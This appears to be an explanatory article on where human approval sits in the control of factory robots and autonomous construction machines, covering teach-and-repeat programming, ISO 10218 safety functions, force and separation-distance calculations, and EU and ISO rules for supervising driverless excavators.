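# Competitive pressure to remove human approval from factory and construction robots

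## What human approval of a robot means

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine, most often a jointed arm, that moves parts or tools to weld, paint, assemble or carry. Human approval of a robot is any arrangement under which the machine may not move, begin a job or enter service until a person permits it. Manufacturers have used robots for more than half a century, and contractors have begun to run excavators with nobody in the cab. The spread of such machines has strengthened the commercial argument that a firm whose robots wait for a person to approve each movement will lose to competitors that do not require this. Others answer that there are good reasons to keep human approval, and that the rules should oblige every firm to do so.

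Ordinary factory robots have never waited for a person to approve each movement during production, so the commercial argument, taken literally, describes almost no existing factory. People give approval at other times. The open questions are which of those approvals firms should keep, and what to do about newer robots whose software produces movements that nobody has tested beforehand.

### Teach and repeat

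A trained worker teaches a newly installed robot arm its task, usually in manual mode, the mode for teaching and testing, in which a person directly controls the robot at reduced speed. The worker uses a teach pendant (a portable control unit) to move the arm to each point along a path and store that position. Firms set up most robot systems this way, according to *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a technical chapter from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. The method is usually called "teach-and-repeat" and dates back to at least 1987, when the name appeared in OSHA's *Guidelines For Robotics Safety*.

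The worker then tests the program by running it slowly, often one line at a time, correcting the points that are off, and running it again faster. The controller described in ABB's *Product manual* (2025) has an optional high-speed manual mode, used only for checking programs, in which the arm starts slowly and the worker raises the speed in steps to the programmed value. OSHA expects the integrator, the company that builds the robot into a working cell, to document a risk assessment and carry out acceptance tests on site before the first production run. The factory then verifies the results.

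After that, someone switches the robot to automatic mode, and it runs its task without a person controlling its movements. In this mode a robot can only run a program of pre-defined tasks, and nobody can edit the program, according to *Operational Mode*, a page from the manual of the robot maker Universal Robots. Buyers of such machines pay for repeatability, which is how closely the arm returns to a programmed position each time.

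### Seven points at which a person can refuse

A person can veto what a robot does at seven points, listed here from the tightest control to the loosest. One approval covers a moment of motion at the first point and can cover years of it at the last.

1. Holding an enabling device. This hand-held switch has three positions, and in manual mode the robot moves only while a person keeps the switch in the middle one. Letting go stops the robot. So does squeezing harder, since a frightened hand may clench. ABB makes the person holding the switch responsible for watching the space around the robot. The buttons in Doosan Robotics' *Manual Mode* follow a similar principle: the robot moves only while someone presses one.
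2. Approving each movement. Under movement-by-movement approval, a person must permit each movement before the robot makes it.
3. Approving a task. Under task approval, a person permits a whole job or plan, and the robot's software chooses the movements.
4. Starting and resetting. A person presses start. A person may also have to press reset after a protective stop, an automatic halt triggered by a safeguard (a fence, interlock, scanner or similar measure that keeps people from a machine's hazards).
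5. Answering exceptions. Under supervision by exception, the robot works alone and a person steps in only when it stops or signals for help.
6. Monitoring with a stop button. A person watches one machine or several and can halt them. On ABB's controller, releasing the emergency stop afterwards does not restart the robot; it only makes a restart possible.
7. Approving the design before use. Engineers and managers examine the risk assessment, test the finished installation and decide whether it may enter service.

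What the robot does when a person does nothing depends on the point at which that person is involved. If nobody holds the enabling device, or nobody has approved the next movement, the task or the start, the robot stays still. Under supervision by exception, the robot keeps working until its own software detects trouble, so the supervision depends on how well the software does that. Under monitoring, the robot carries on unless the person watching notices a problem and reacts in time to stop it.

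Movement-by-movement approval is the rarest item on the list. The closest equivalent on a factory controller is stepping, in which each key press runs one line of the program. Makers mostly treat stepping as a way to test programs. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Types of program sequence* permits it only in manual mode, and ABB lists it only among manual-mode tasks, but a Yamaha controller manual also describes a step key in its chapter on *"AUTO" mode*. A worker who steps through a program approves lines of code, and not every line moves the robot. In the Yamaha manual's five-line sample program, one line switches an output, another waits for input signals, and only one moves the arm.

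### A welding cell, an assembly cell and an excavator

In a cell where one robot arm welds brackets behind a fence, a worker controls the arm closely only before production. While teaching the arm, the worker holds the enabling device and may step through the program line by line. The worker then leaves the cell, closes the gate and selects automatic mode. On most ABB controllers, somebody must then acknowledge a dialog box, according to *How to switch operation mode*, a post on the company's user forum. After someone presses start, nobody approves individual movements, and an enabling device has no effect, as Universal Robots notes of its own arms. If a person opens the gate, the robot halts. In the arrangement that OSHA described in 1987, it stays halted until someone has shut the gate and pressed a switch outside the fence. A technician frees jams and corrects bad grips. An emergency stop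 is within reach, though ABB warns that it does not replace safeguards.

A person therefore approves the weld path once, at validation, the formal check that the finished cell does what its risk assessment requires. A cell that finished one bracket a minute would repeat that path 480 times in an eight-hour shift without further approval. One approval can cover every repetition because each is, for practical purposes, the same movement that somebody watched during testing.

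According to OSHA, the robot's motion is predictable only as long as the workpiece and the surroundings stay constant. Long programs also contain movements that happen rarely, and one program can call another that runs at a different speed, so even a taught robot can surprise people who work beside it. The agency therefore wants employers to keep re-testing after acceptance. One quick method is to compare checksums, short codes computed from the safety settings, to see whether anyone has changed the settings since the last inspection.

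In the assembly cell, software makes the plan. An early example is Spitfire, a 13-foot welding arm at Carnegie Mellon University, which one of its developers described in Scientific American's *Who's the Boss?* in the 2010s. The robot's computer used the design file of a metal vehicle frame to plan which parts to order, how to cut the tubing and in what sequence to weld. A projector then displayed instructions on the frame, and an engineer, Michael Dawson-Haggerty, placed the parts as directed. Spitfire made most of the welds, and Dawson-Haggerty followed the instructions to weld by hand where the arm could not reach.

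This cell looks quite different from the fenced one when checked against the list. An enabling device would still matter whenever a technician had to move the arm by hand control. Nobody approved Spitfire's individual movements. The natural point for a veto is task approval, after the plan is finished and before the first weld, but the developer's account includes no such sign-off. Dawson-Haggerty had a veto in practice, because the work could not go on until he had placed the parts, and he could have declined to place them. He was also there to handle exceptions and notice trouble. Approval of the design covers less here than in the welding cell, because each new product brings a new plan, and the engineers who validate the planning software have not seen the plans it will make later.

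With a person at every stage, this team still built the frame in 10 hours, compared with 89 for a group of hired experts. The robot's own developers ran only one demonstration and did not test a version without a person, so the result does not show how much time the person's presence added.

Of the three, the excavator operates under the loosest human approval. Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company, fits excavators with sensors and computers, and Obando (2026) reported in *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* that the cab is now empty on a number of US sites. A site manager approves the task by setting the initial plan, and a learned model then plans and carries out the motions. Nobody holds an enabling device while the machine digs, and nobody approves individual scoops. The company's chief technology officer told Oitzman (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics’ first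 operator-free excavator deployments take off*, that the system checks its own progress and will "call home if it gets stuck". Approval of the design was based on a year of work on active sites under human supervision.

Resetting has changed too. If a person comes too close, the excavator stops and restarts only when the area is clear, without anyone having to look around and press a button, according to the company's description in Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026). Some factories already work this way. OSHA accepts automatic resumption in certain collaborative applications, where people and the robot share the safeguarded space for part of the work, if sensors have confirmed that everyone has left.

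Bedrock says its arrangement has a "person in the loop". The phrase could equally describe a worker gripping an enabling device or the one operator who supervised three autonomous rollers on a runway project in Puerto Rico (Raczon, 2026, *Autonomous Equipment Creeps Even Closer to Conventional Jobsites*). These people have very different powers over a machine's next movement, so naming the approval point is more informative.

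### Why learned controllers reopen the question

The excavator's movements come from a learned controller, which is robot control software that developers train on data. It can produce movements that nobody programmed or tested individually. In an account in ENR, a construction trade magazine, several very experienced operators, each with a different way of doing the job, teach the system, which combines what they know. A learned controller has no stored list of points that an engineer can read through and correct, as a taught weld path does. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer kind, the vision-language-action model, which takes in images and written instructions and generates control commands much as a chatbot generates the next word.

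In digging, for example, the movements keep changing because each bucketful alters the ground, as Move the Needle points out. There is no fixed path to approve at validation, so an approver can sign off only the controller, based on how it behaved in the situations that testers happened to try. A year of supervised digging may be good evidence about ordinary digging, but it is poor evidence about situations that never came up.

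Vendors advertise robots that can adapt to unforeseen situations, an ability that makes the approver's job hard. Bedrock Robotics' *Advanced Autonomy for the Built World* promises a system that "doesn't just follow commands" but works around problems. Boston Dynamics' *Advancing autonomous robotics for safer, more efficient construction operations* says that models from the company FieldAI handle scenarios outside their explicit training, without fixed paths. These sales claims are not evidence of how well the machines cope. Bedrock also promises capabilities that improve continuously. If the improvements arrive as software changes, the controller in use will differ somewhat from the one a person approved. Perlo and colleagues argue that high autonomy and continuous learning strain existing safety testing methods for similar reasons.

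Learning and novelty do not always go together, though. A learned controller that no longer changes may make nearly the same movement every time if it places identical parts in an unchanging cell. Spitfire's planner could produce a sequence that nobody had seen because the design file was new. Baxter, a two-armed factory robot of the same period, was an intermediate case. A person guided its arms through a task, and it repeated the task while adjusting to parts that arrived at irregular places and times. The relevant question for approval is whether anyone has watched this movement, or one very close to it, before. An unwatched movement need not be dangerous, since engineers can use separate safety functions to cap a robot's speed, force and reach, whatever the controller commands.

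Teach-and-repeat robots repeat the same taught movements, so there was no point in a person approving each one during production. A learned controller may produce a new movement every few seconds. A firm can have a person check these movements, or it can approve only the task and rely on some mix of testing, limits and exception handling.

### What the approval is for

One purpose of approval is to protect people from injury. The enabling device exists almost solely for this. A reset button outside the fence also serves this purpose by giving someone a chance to check that nobody is still inside. OSHA describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent the signal to resume, and the robot struck the worker. To prevent injury, a person must veto a movement before it starts or within a fraction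 of a second afterward.

Approval can also serve as quality control, in which a person checks whether the weld is sound or the trench has the right profile. This check can often wait until the robot has finished, because a shop can redo a bad weld. Machines have taken over part of this work too. A welding expert typically tunes about 20 settings, such as voltage and wire feed, before a job. Spitfire ran trial welds, measured them and adjusted the settings itself.

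Approval also keeps people in charge, because a human decides what the machine does, can withdraw permission, and answers for the result. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a highly autonomous robotic surgeon that removes a healthy organ by mistake, and ask whom the patient should blame and how to collect damages. Withdrawing permission takes planning. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues in *Physical AI Safety* that automation teams must define in advance the approved states a robot enters when it loses its authorization.

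An argument that succeeds for one of these purposes can fail for another. A fence may protect a worker better than a watchful colleague does, and a sensor can inspect a weld, but neither can replace the person who decides that the job should go ahead. Keeping people in charge probably does not require a person to approve every movement, however. A site manager who sets the digging plan has already decided what the excavator will do, and approving each scoop would not make the manager much more accountable for the result.

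## What the safety standards require of factory robots

Most industrial countries base their safety rules for factory robots on one international standard, ISO 10218. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a new edition in February 2025, the first since 2011. The standard does not require a person to approve each movement of a robot in automatic mode, but people must still decide when production starts and, after many kinds of stop, when it may restart. Sensors and control circuits provide most of the protection for people near a moving arm.

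### The two parts of ISO 10218

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* is mainly for manufacturers and covers the robot alone, which ISO treats as an incomplete machine because it has no tool or task yet. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) is for integrators and covers the finished robot application and the robot cell. The application includes the tool, the workpiece, the task program and supporting equipment, and the cell adds the safeguards. In *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025), Roberta Nelson Shea, who has chaired the ISO working group on industrial robot safety and works for Universal Robots, points out that a factory that buys the pieces and assembles its own cell must also follow Part 2. She adds that a cell need not have a fence, since scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can protect people instead.

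A safety function is a control function whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as the circuit that stops the arm when someone opens a gate. The 2011 edition of Part 1 required just a few, by Nelson Shea's account, and the new edition requires more than 20. Each must reach a stated reliability. A companion standard, ISO 13849-1, grades that reliability from performance level a to e by how rarely the function fails dangerously. Level d, the usual grade for robots, means less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

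The 2011 edition required level d and a duplicated circuit for almost every function. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of ISO's robotics committee, integrators can now either accept the default level that Part 2 gives for each function or justify a different one with a more thorough risk assessment and more paperwork. The default is level c for the emergency stop, which a person presses, and level d for the protective stop, which a gate switch or sensor triggers. The maximum failure rate allowed at level c is three times that at level d. The lower requirement for the emergency stop makes sense if it is a backup for when the protective stop has not dealt with the danger.

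The requirements are lower for very weak robots. Part 1 now has a Class I for robots with a moving mass of up to 10 kg, a force of up to 50 newtons and a speed of up to 250 mm per second, according to *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, an account of the final draft by KAN, Germany's commission on safety standards. The safety functions of these robots usually need only level b. All other robots, the vast majority, belong to Class II.

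### Manual mode

Manual mode is for work within reach of a powered arm. OSHA notes that some production safeguards may be inactive in this mode, so a speed limit and the enabling device take their place. No part of the robot application may move faster than 250 mm per second, which is less than a sixth of the walking speed that safety engineers normally assume. At that speed, a person has a fair chance of stepping aside. If a worker takes half a second to let go of the enabling device, the arm can travel 12.5 cm before it begins to stop, compared with 1 metre if it were moving at 2 m per second.

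OSHA describes an accident in which a robot moved unexpectedly during programming and struck a worker. The agency lists the lack of an enabling device on the worker's pendant as one possible cause. According to KAN, the new edition requires an emergency stop and a three-position enabling switch on any portable device that can start a movement, even a phone or a tablet. A tablet that only displays quality data needs neither.

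The new edition also relies less on the worker's grip on the enabling switch. In guidance on the older edition, DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, said a firm could omit safety-rated monitoring of the 250 mm/s speed limit if its risk assessment supported this. The switch was then the only protection. The controller of a Class II robot must now also monitor the speed safely, according to *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft with two safety specialists at the automation company KEBA. A worker must still hold the switch for the robot to move, but protection no longer depends on the worker reacting quickly if a software fault lets the arm speed up.

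The American National Standards Institute's article *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists a high-speed manual mode among the modes the standard covers. KAN reported that the final draft no longer permitted high-speed manual operation with some protective devices switched off, which engineers had used to observe a process up close. These accounts are compatible if the standard allows the high-speed mode only with the protective devices working.

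### Automatic mode, stops and restarts

The European standard *EN 775:1992* described an automatic mode in which the control system "can operate in accordance with the task program". For a conventional fenced cell, OSHA expects every safeguard to be active in this mode and the operator to have no access to the hazards at any time.

A person has to put the robot into this mode. The selector must lock in each position, or the manufacturer can use another method, such as access codes. KAN explains that the new edition treats selecting a mode and activating it as separate steps, so that a wrong selection is not dangerous by itself. Only one control station, local or remote, may be active at a time, so a manager in an office cannot start the arm while a technician beside it is using the pendant.

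Part 1 has a clause on the means of starting automatic operation. The European edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), links this clause to the starting rule in the EU's Machinery Directive, which allows a machine to start only when someone deliberately operates a control provided for that purpose. The directive makes an exception for machinery in automatic mode, which may restart without anyone's intervention as long as this creates no hazard.

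A protective stop involves no human decision, but the restart may require one if a person could still be inside. A worker inside may be crouching behind a fixture, out of sight of every sensor, when a colleague shuts the gate. Part 2 has one clause on people trapped in the safeguarded space and another on unexpected restarts. The usual remedy is a manual reset. Under ISO 13849-1, the reset button must be outside the danger zone, at a place with a good view into it. Pressing the button must not set the robot moving, but only allow the controller to accept a separate start command. No sensor checks how carefully the person pressing reset has looked inside, so this is the point in automatic operation where safety depends most on human judgement.

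Where the robot resumes automatically because sensors can monitor the whole space, it first holds still with its motors powered. The new edition calls this monitored standstill. Any movement during the standstill triggers an immediate stop, much like an emergency stop. OSHA says that keeping the power on shortens the interruption and reduces wear on the electrical contacts. The standard previously listed this function among the techniques for collaborative applications, but KAN reports that the committee removed it because many ordinary cells need it too.

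| Function | What triggers it | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mode selection | A person turns a key or enters a code | Yes, at each change of mode |
| Reduced speed in manual mode | The controller enforces the limit | No |
| Enabling device | A person holds the switch in its middle position | Yes, for as long as the robot moves |
| Start of automatic operation | A person gives a start command | Yes, at each start |
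| Protective stop | A gate switch, scanner or light curtain | No |
| Manual reset | A person checks the space and presses a button | Yes, after each stop of this kind |
| Automatic resumption | Sensors find the space empty | No |
| Emergency stop | A person presses a button | Yes, in an emergency |

### No requirement to approve each movement

No clause heading in either part of ISO 10218 is about approving individual movements. The headings on control in Part 1 cover unexpected start-up, interlocks, status lights, operating modes, and the means of controlling the robot and starting automatic operation. Part 2 adds local and remote control, enabling devices, control stations and simultaneous motion. The clauses may contain requirements that their headings do not mention, but a requirement to approve each movement would contradict the meaning of automatic mode.

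The standard therefore does not require the movement-by-movement approval that a firm might remove from a conventional cell. A cautious firm may still add an approval step, but it cannot use that step to save money on safeguards, because the protective stop is mandatory. An integrator who replaced the scanner with an attentive approver would no longer meet Part 2.

Hand-guided control comes closest to continuous human approval in automatic mode. The worker leads the arm by hand while pressing a hold-to-run control, and the arm moves only under that guidance, so the worker decides on every movement. OSHA gives the example of a worker who guides a robot to lift a heavy box and place it on a truck. Hand-guided control is one of several options for people working close to robots, and an integrator chooses it because the job needs a person's guidance.

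### Collaborative applications and force limits

The new edition uses the term "collaborative application" instead of "collaborative robot", because a robot's safety depends on how it is used. A weak, slow arm with rounded edges becomes dangerous if it carries a blade. Most of the requirements come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that ISO has now incorporated into the main standard.

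Besides hand guiding, an integrator can choose power and force limiting, under which the robot may touch people but not hard enough to injure them. The limits depend on the part of the body and on whether the robot pushes a person who can move away (transient contact) or traps a hand or an arm against something fixed (quasi-static contact). ISO/TS 15066 set the force limit for a trapped hand at 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kg, and allowed twice as much for a brief push. Pressure has separate limits, which matter most for sharp or narrow surfaces. OSHA says the limits should prevent pain, and that integrators must prevent contact with the face, temples and throat.

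These limits restrict speed. ISO/TS 15066 modelled the body as a spring and gave the highest permissible contact speed as

v = F / √(μk)

where F is the force limit for the body part, k is the stiffness of that part, and μ is the reduced mass of the two bodies in the collision. The reduced mass is 1 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂), where m₁ is the effective mass of the body part and m₂ that of the robot's moving parts and load.

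For a brief push against the chest, the specification used a force limit of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kg. If the robot's effective moving mass is 10 kg, the reduced mass is 8 kg and the maximum permitted speed is 0.63 m per second. If a heavier load raises the moving mass to 20 kg, that speed falls to 0.48 m per second. A hard-edged tool could reduce it further, because the pressure limit would then be reached before the force limit.

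The formula gives a starting point, and the integrator then has to measure actual contact forces and pressures on the finished application. If a reading is too high, the integrator has to slow the robot, pad it or change the task. This is why, as OSHA observes, force-limited robots usually run at much lower speeds and with much smaller loads than they could physically manage. They are slow because they may hit someone, not because a person has to approve their actions.

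### Speed and separation monitoring

Under speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how close people are, and the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach it. Because the robot never touches a moving person, it can go faster, but it needs room. ISO labels Part 2's annex on the required distance normative, so anyone who uses this method and claims to follow the standard must comply with the annex. The annex with the force limits is only informative.

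ISO/TS 15066 calculated the separation distance by adding up everything that can shrink the gap between the moment a person comes too close and the moment the robot is at rest:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Z

- S is the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop in time.
- Sh is the distance the person walks while the system reacts and the robot brakes. It equals the walking speed multiplied by the sum of the reaction time and the stopping time.
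- Sr is the distance the robot travels during the reaction time, before braking begins. It equals the robot's speed multiplied by the reaction time.
- Ss is the distance the robot travels while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, an allowance for how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects the person.
- Z is the uncertainty in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The specification counted these as two separate terms.

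The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the person and the robot head straight towards each other. Safety engineers normally take 1.6 m per second as the person's walking speed.

Suppose a robot moves at 1 m per second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the robot then needs 0.3 seconds to stop. If it brakes at a steady rate, it travels 0.15 m while braking, which is half its initial speed multiplied by the stopping time. The example below also assumes 0.85 m for a person's reach and 0.10 m for measurement error. A second robot moves at 2 m per second and brakes equally hard, so it needs 0.6 seconds to stop.

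| Term | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Sh, the person's approach | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 m |
| Sr, travel before braking | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 2 × 0.1 = 0.20 m |
| Ss, travel while braking | 1 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 m | 2 × 0.6 / 2 = 0.60 m |
| C, reach into the area | 0.85 m | 0.85 m |
| Z, measurement error | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| S, total | 1.84 m | 2.87 m |

Doubling the robot's speed adds 1.03 m, or 56%, to the required separation distance. Nearly half of the increase is the distance a person covers by walking for another 0.3 seconds before the robot stops. Most of the rest is braking distance, which quadruples. If the robot were a single point on an open floor, the area that has to stay clear would grow from about 11 to 26 square metres. A real arm's reach makes both areas larger. A factory that wants the faster robot has to give it more floor space or, if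 people often walk through the larger area, accept more interruptions.

The robot's speed can vary during a shift. OSHA describes installations that slow the arm when someone enters an outer zone and stop it when the person comes closer. In the example, the robot could work at 2 m per second while nobody is within 2.87 m, but it would have to slow to 1 m per second before anyone came within 1.84 m. Many integrators combine this method with force limiting, so that the arm runs fast when nobody is near and slows to a speed at which contact is permissible when a worker approaches.

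Reaction time adds a lot to the required gap in this formula, because the person and the robot both keep moving while the system reacts. With the robot moving at 2 m per second, each extra tenth of a second adds 0.36 m. If a person with a stop button replaced the scanner and took one second to respond, the gap would grow from 2.87 m to 6.11 m with everything else unchanged. The standard can allow fast robots near people because the stop is automatic.

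### What is voluntary and what is law

The American version of ISO 10218 is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. In September 2025, the Association for Advancing Automation (A3, 2025), an industry group, published the first two parts, which adopt the ISO texts. A third part covers companies that use robot cells. ISO does not write requirements for users, so experts from the United States and Canada developed this part, according to Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard* (2026).

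Compliance with R15.06 is voluntary. No federal regulation deals specifically with industrial robots. OSHA calls using current standards a best practice, though its own technical chapter still refers to the 2012 edition. The binding rules apply to many kinds of machinery and require employers to guard dangerous machines, keep electrical equipment safe, provide protective gear and control hazardous energy during maintenance.

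The federal rule on hazardous energy, known as lockout/tagout, gives workers a stronger veto than anything in ISO 10218. Before servicing a machine, a worker isolates its power and attaches a personal lock. Normally only that worker may remove the lock, so the robot cannot run again until the person most at risk agrees. Federal law does not give anyone a veto over the robot's movements in production.

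Voluntary standards can still have legal consequences. Federal law also requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized serious hazards, and OSHA can cite an industry standard as evidence that a hazard was recognized. OSHA says that employers typically write compliance with R15.06 into an integrator's statement of work and verify it when they accept the installation. The integrator then owes the customer compliance under the contract, even where regulations don't require it. A firm that dropped a safeguard required only by R15.06 could therefore breach the general rule on machine guarding, its duty to its workers or a contract, even though it would not break a law specific to robots.

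European Union law sets general safety requirements, and the European edition of the standard describes itself as "one voluntary means" of meeting them. The standard carries more weight there than in the United States because the European Commission listed both parts of it in the EU's Official Journal on 7 September 2026. If a manufacturer follows the standard, the law now presumes that its machine meets the requirements the standard covers; otherwise, the manufacturer has to demonstrate safety in some other way. National standards bodies must withdraw conflicting older standards by March 2027. A new Machinery Regulation will replace the current directive in January 2027, and its additions include a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machinery.

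### Humanoid robots and AI in safety functions

ISO 10218 only partly covers humanoid robots. Its definition of an industrial robot includes an arm on a mobile platform, which could include a humanoid's arms, but the standard excludes hazards that arise from mobility in such cases. These hazards are serious for humanoids because most need power to stay upright. Cutting the power makes a bolted-down arm safe, but it could make a two-legged robot fall on the person whose approach triggered the stop.

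ISO's robotics committee has been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. It was still a draft in 2025. In October 2026, the technology journalist Koetsier (2026) judged in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that standards for humanoids working outside safety fences were nowhere near ready, although manufacturers expected to deploy such machines within 18 months. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that key safety standards were being adapted too slowly to keep up with the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, and fewer with standards.

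What the standards require of AI depends largely on what the software does. A learned controller that moves an arm can in principle be used under ISO 10218, because safety functions can limit the arm's speed, force and reach. The risk assessment is difficult for the integrator, because those limits do not prevent the arm from dropping a part or pointing a hot torch the wrong way.

AI that performs a safety function itself, such as recognizing people in a camera image, is harder to cover. KAN reported that the final drafts of ISO 10218 did not support self-developing AI in safety functions, although the new EU machinery law has requirements on the subject. Performance levels depend largely on how often components fail, but a neural network can mistake a crouching worker for a pallet even when its hardware is working properly, so a low hardware failure rate is weak evidence that the system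 is safe.

In 2025, ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, were still preparing a technical specification on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It follows a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which described the problems and possible methods but set no requirements. An integrator who installs a learned controller can avoid these problems by keeping AI out of the safety functions and using a conventional scanner to stop the arm.

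## What the rules require of autonomous construction machines

A driverless excavator travels and digs up its own surroundings, so a contractor cannot bolt it down, fence it off and test it in the place where it will work for years, as a factory can with a robot. Rules for construction machines therefore rely heavily on decisions, often made daily, about where people may go. The rules usually call for a person to start the machine, monitor it from a distance and stop it in an emergency. The European Union, the United States and Japan do not require anyone to approve each movement of an excavator, roller or dump truck, although European law comes close to requiring this for some lifting work.

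### Why a building site is harder to safeguard

In *建設機械施工における安全確保に関する一考察*, a paper on construction machine safety, 茂木, 山口 and 油田 (2023) argue that earthwork is harder to automate than manufacturing because conditions differ from site to site and change daily with the weather, and because the things contractors build are large. They also argue that day-to-day safety still depends on operators and other workers.

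A loaded dump truck needs more room to stop on a wet slope than on dry, level ground, so contractors cannot rely on a single measured stopping time as they could with a factory robot. Digging also creates new hazards, so a route that was safe in the morning may end at a trench by the afternoon.

If a roller's positioning fails, it can drive out of its work area, unlike a fixed arm, whose reach is limited by its length. Safeguards on a construction site therefore have to keep machines inside the work area as well as keep people out of it.

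People are also harder to control on a building site than in a factory. A factory usually has one employer, who controls entry and trains everyone inside. A building site has crews from several subcontractors, truck drivers who come for ten minutes and surveyors who come once a week. Japanese safety law already makes the main contractor responsible for coordinating the firms' work and planning where machines go, according to 厚生労働省's *機械の無人運転における安全確保等に関する専門家検討会 中間とりまとめ* (2026), an interim report by an expert panel at Japan's labour ministry.

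Japan's association of construction equipment makers told this panel that a machine alone cannot fully prevent contact with people, so contractors must set aside areas and keep everyone out of them. Equipment makers have an interest in passing this duty to their customers, but the contractors' federation also wanted to keep people and crewed machines out of the work area, and it accepted that contractors should assess the risk of contact.

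### The European Union's supervisory function

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the new Machinery Regulation, is binding and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers how manufacturers design and build machines. Member states may add their own rules to protect workers who use the machines, as long as those rules do not allow modifications that conflict with the Regulation.

The Regulation distinguishes a driver from a supervisor. A driver is responsible for the machine's movement and may ride on it, walk beside it or guide it by remote control. A supervisor is responsible for overseeing autonomous mobile machinery, which the Regulation defines as having a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions "without permanent interaction of an operator". An excavator that needed constant attention to avoid hitting people would therefore not qualify as autonomous.

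Section 3.2.4 of Annex III requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function "where relevant", a phrase that the section does not explain. The function must give the supervisor:

- a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in the area where it travels and works
- an alert when an unforeseen or dangerous situation has arisen, or is about to, and requires the supervisor to intervene
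- the ability to stop the machine remotely, start it remotely, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.

The function may not accept any other orders. It must also block these three unless the protective devices are working and the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly. A camera feed would presumably count as indirect sight. The machine must be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

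Under Section 3.2.4, the supervisor gives the start order, and the machine then chooses its own movements until it finishes, stops or raises an alert. The supervisor does not have to approve the movements, so supervision is by exception. A manufacturer could perhaps design an excavator that halts after every scoop and waits for a new start order, since the section does not forbid it, but the excavator would comply equally well without the halts.

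The supervisor does not have to watch all the time. The European Union defines the supervisory function as "remote non permanent surveillance", yet it prohibits the machine from running while the function is inactive. These provisions are compatible if the connection must stay live but the person may look away. The section containing them sets no limit on the number of machines per supervisor and no deadline for answering an alert. If a machine's safety depended on a quick answer, the manufacturer would have to address that in the risk assessment.

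The supervisor can have such a limited role because other parts of Annex III require the control system to perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor is giving orders. If a supervisor presses start while someone is standing behind the excavator, the machine still has to protect that person. Under the Machinery Regulation, the supervisor is expected to look first, but protection must not depend on that check, whereas in a factory cell with a manual reset it often does.

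Depending on the risk assessment, the machine must also work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, or do both. Bedrock Robotics' excavator uses detection devices. An enclosed zone might be cheaper for a quarry with a single entrance. The manufacturer's instructions must describe the intended travel areas, working areas and danger zones, so a contractor can check whether a site fits them.

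The rules for lifting are stricter. Operators of powered lifting machinery must use hold-to-run controls, which keep the machine moving only while a person holds them. The operator can therefore stop the lift at any moment, as a person can stop a robot in manual mode with an enabling device. The Regulation makes an exception for movements in which neither the load nor the machine could collide with anything. In those cases the operator may let go, and the machine may stop automatically at a pre-selected position. That condition would be hard for an automated crane to meet on a crowded site. The Regulation defines lifting as moving unit loads from one level to another, so scooping loose soil probably does not count. An excavator that hoists a pipe into a trench, however, may well come under the stricter rule.

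The EU's AI Act has separate requirements for high-risk AI, but a July 2026 amendment postponed the main ones to December 2027 or August 2028, according to Samsami's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*.

### ISO 17757

The main international safety standard for these machines is ISO 17757, first published in 2017 as *Earth-moving machinery and mining*. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous earth-moving machines and mobile mining machines, on the surface or underground. It addresses the additional hazards that autonomy brings and leaves the machines' ordinary hazards to other standards. A separate standard, ISO 15817, covers plain remote control.

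ISO 17757 applies to the whole system as well as to the individual machine. A stop button on one truck is of limited use if the truck behind it keeps moving. A mine may use equipment from a dozen manufacturers, and in International Mining's *ISO discusses its new standard for autonomy in mining*, an expert named Roley explains that all these products have to work together safely.

The standard includes guidance on stop systems, warning devices and safety signs, according to BSI's *Earth moving machinery and mining autonomous and semi autonomous machine system safety*, a page from the British standards body. Japanese contractors described to the labour ministry's panel what a stop system can look like in practice. They ask manufacturers for several independent ways to stop a machine:

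- The machine stops by itself if it leaves its area or loses communication.
- People can press stop buttons in the cab, on the control tablet or on a hand-held unit.
- An outside sensor, such as a laser barrier at the edge of the area, can also trigger a stop.

Where several driverless machines work together, the contractors halt all of them before anyone goes in to deal with a fault.

ISO's guidance on safe use applies to the environment defined for the system, so access control is important. If a contractor defines an area as free of people and then lets a surveyor walk through it, the safety assessment no longer describes the site.

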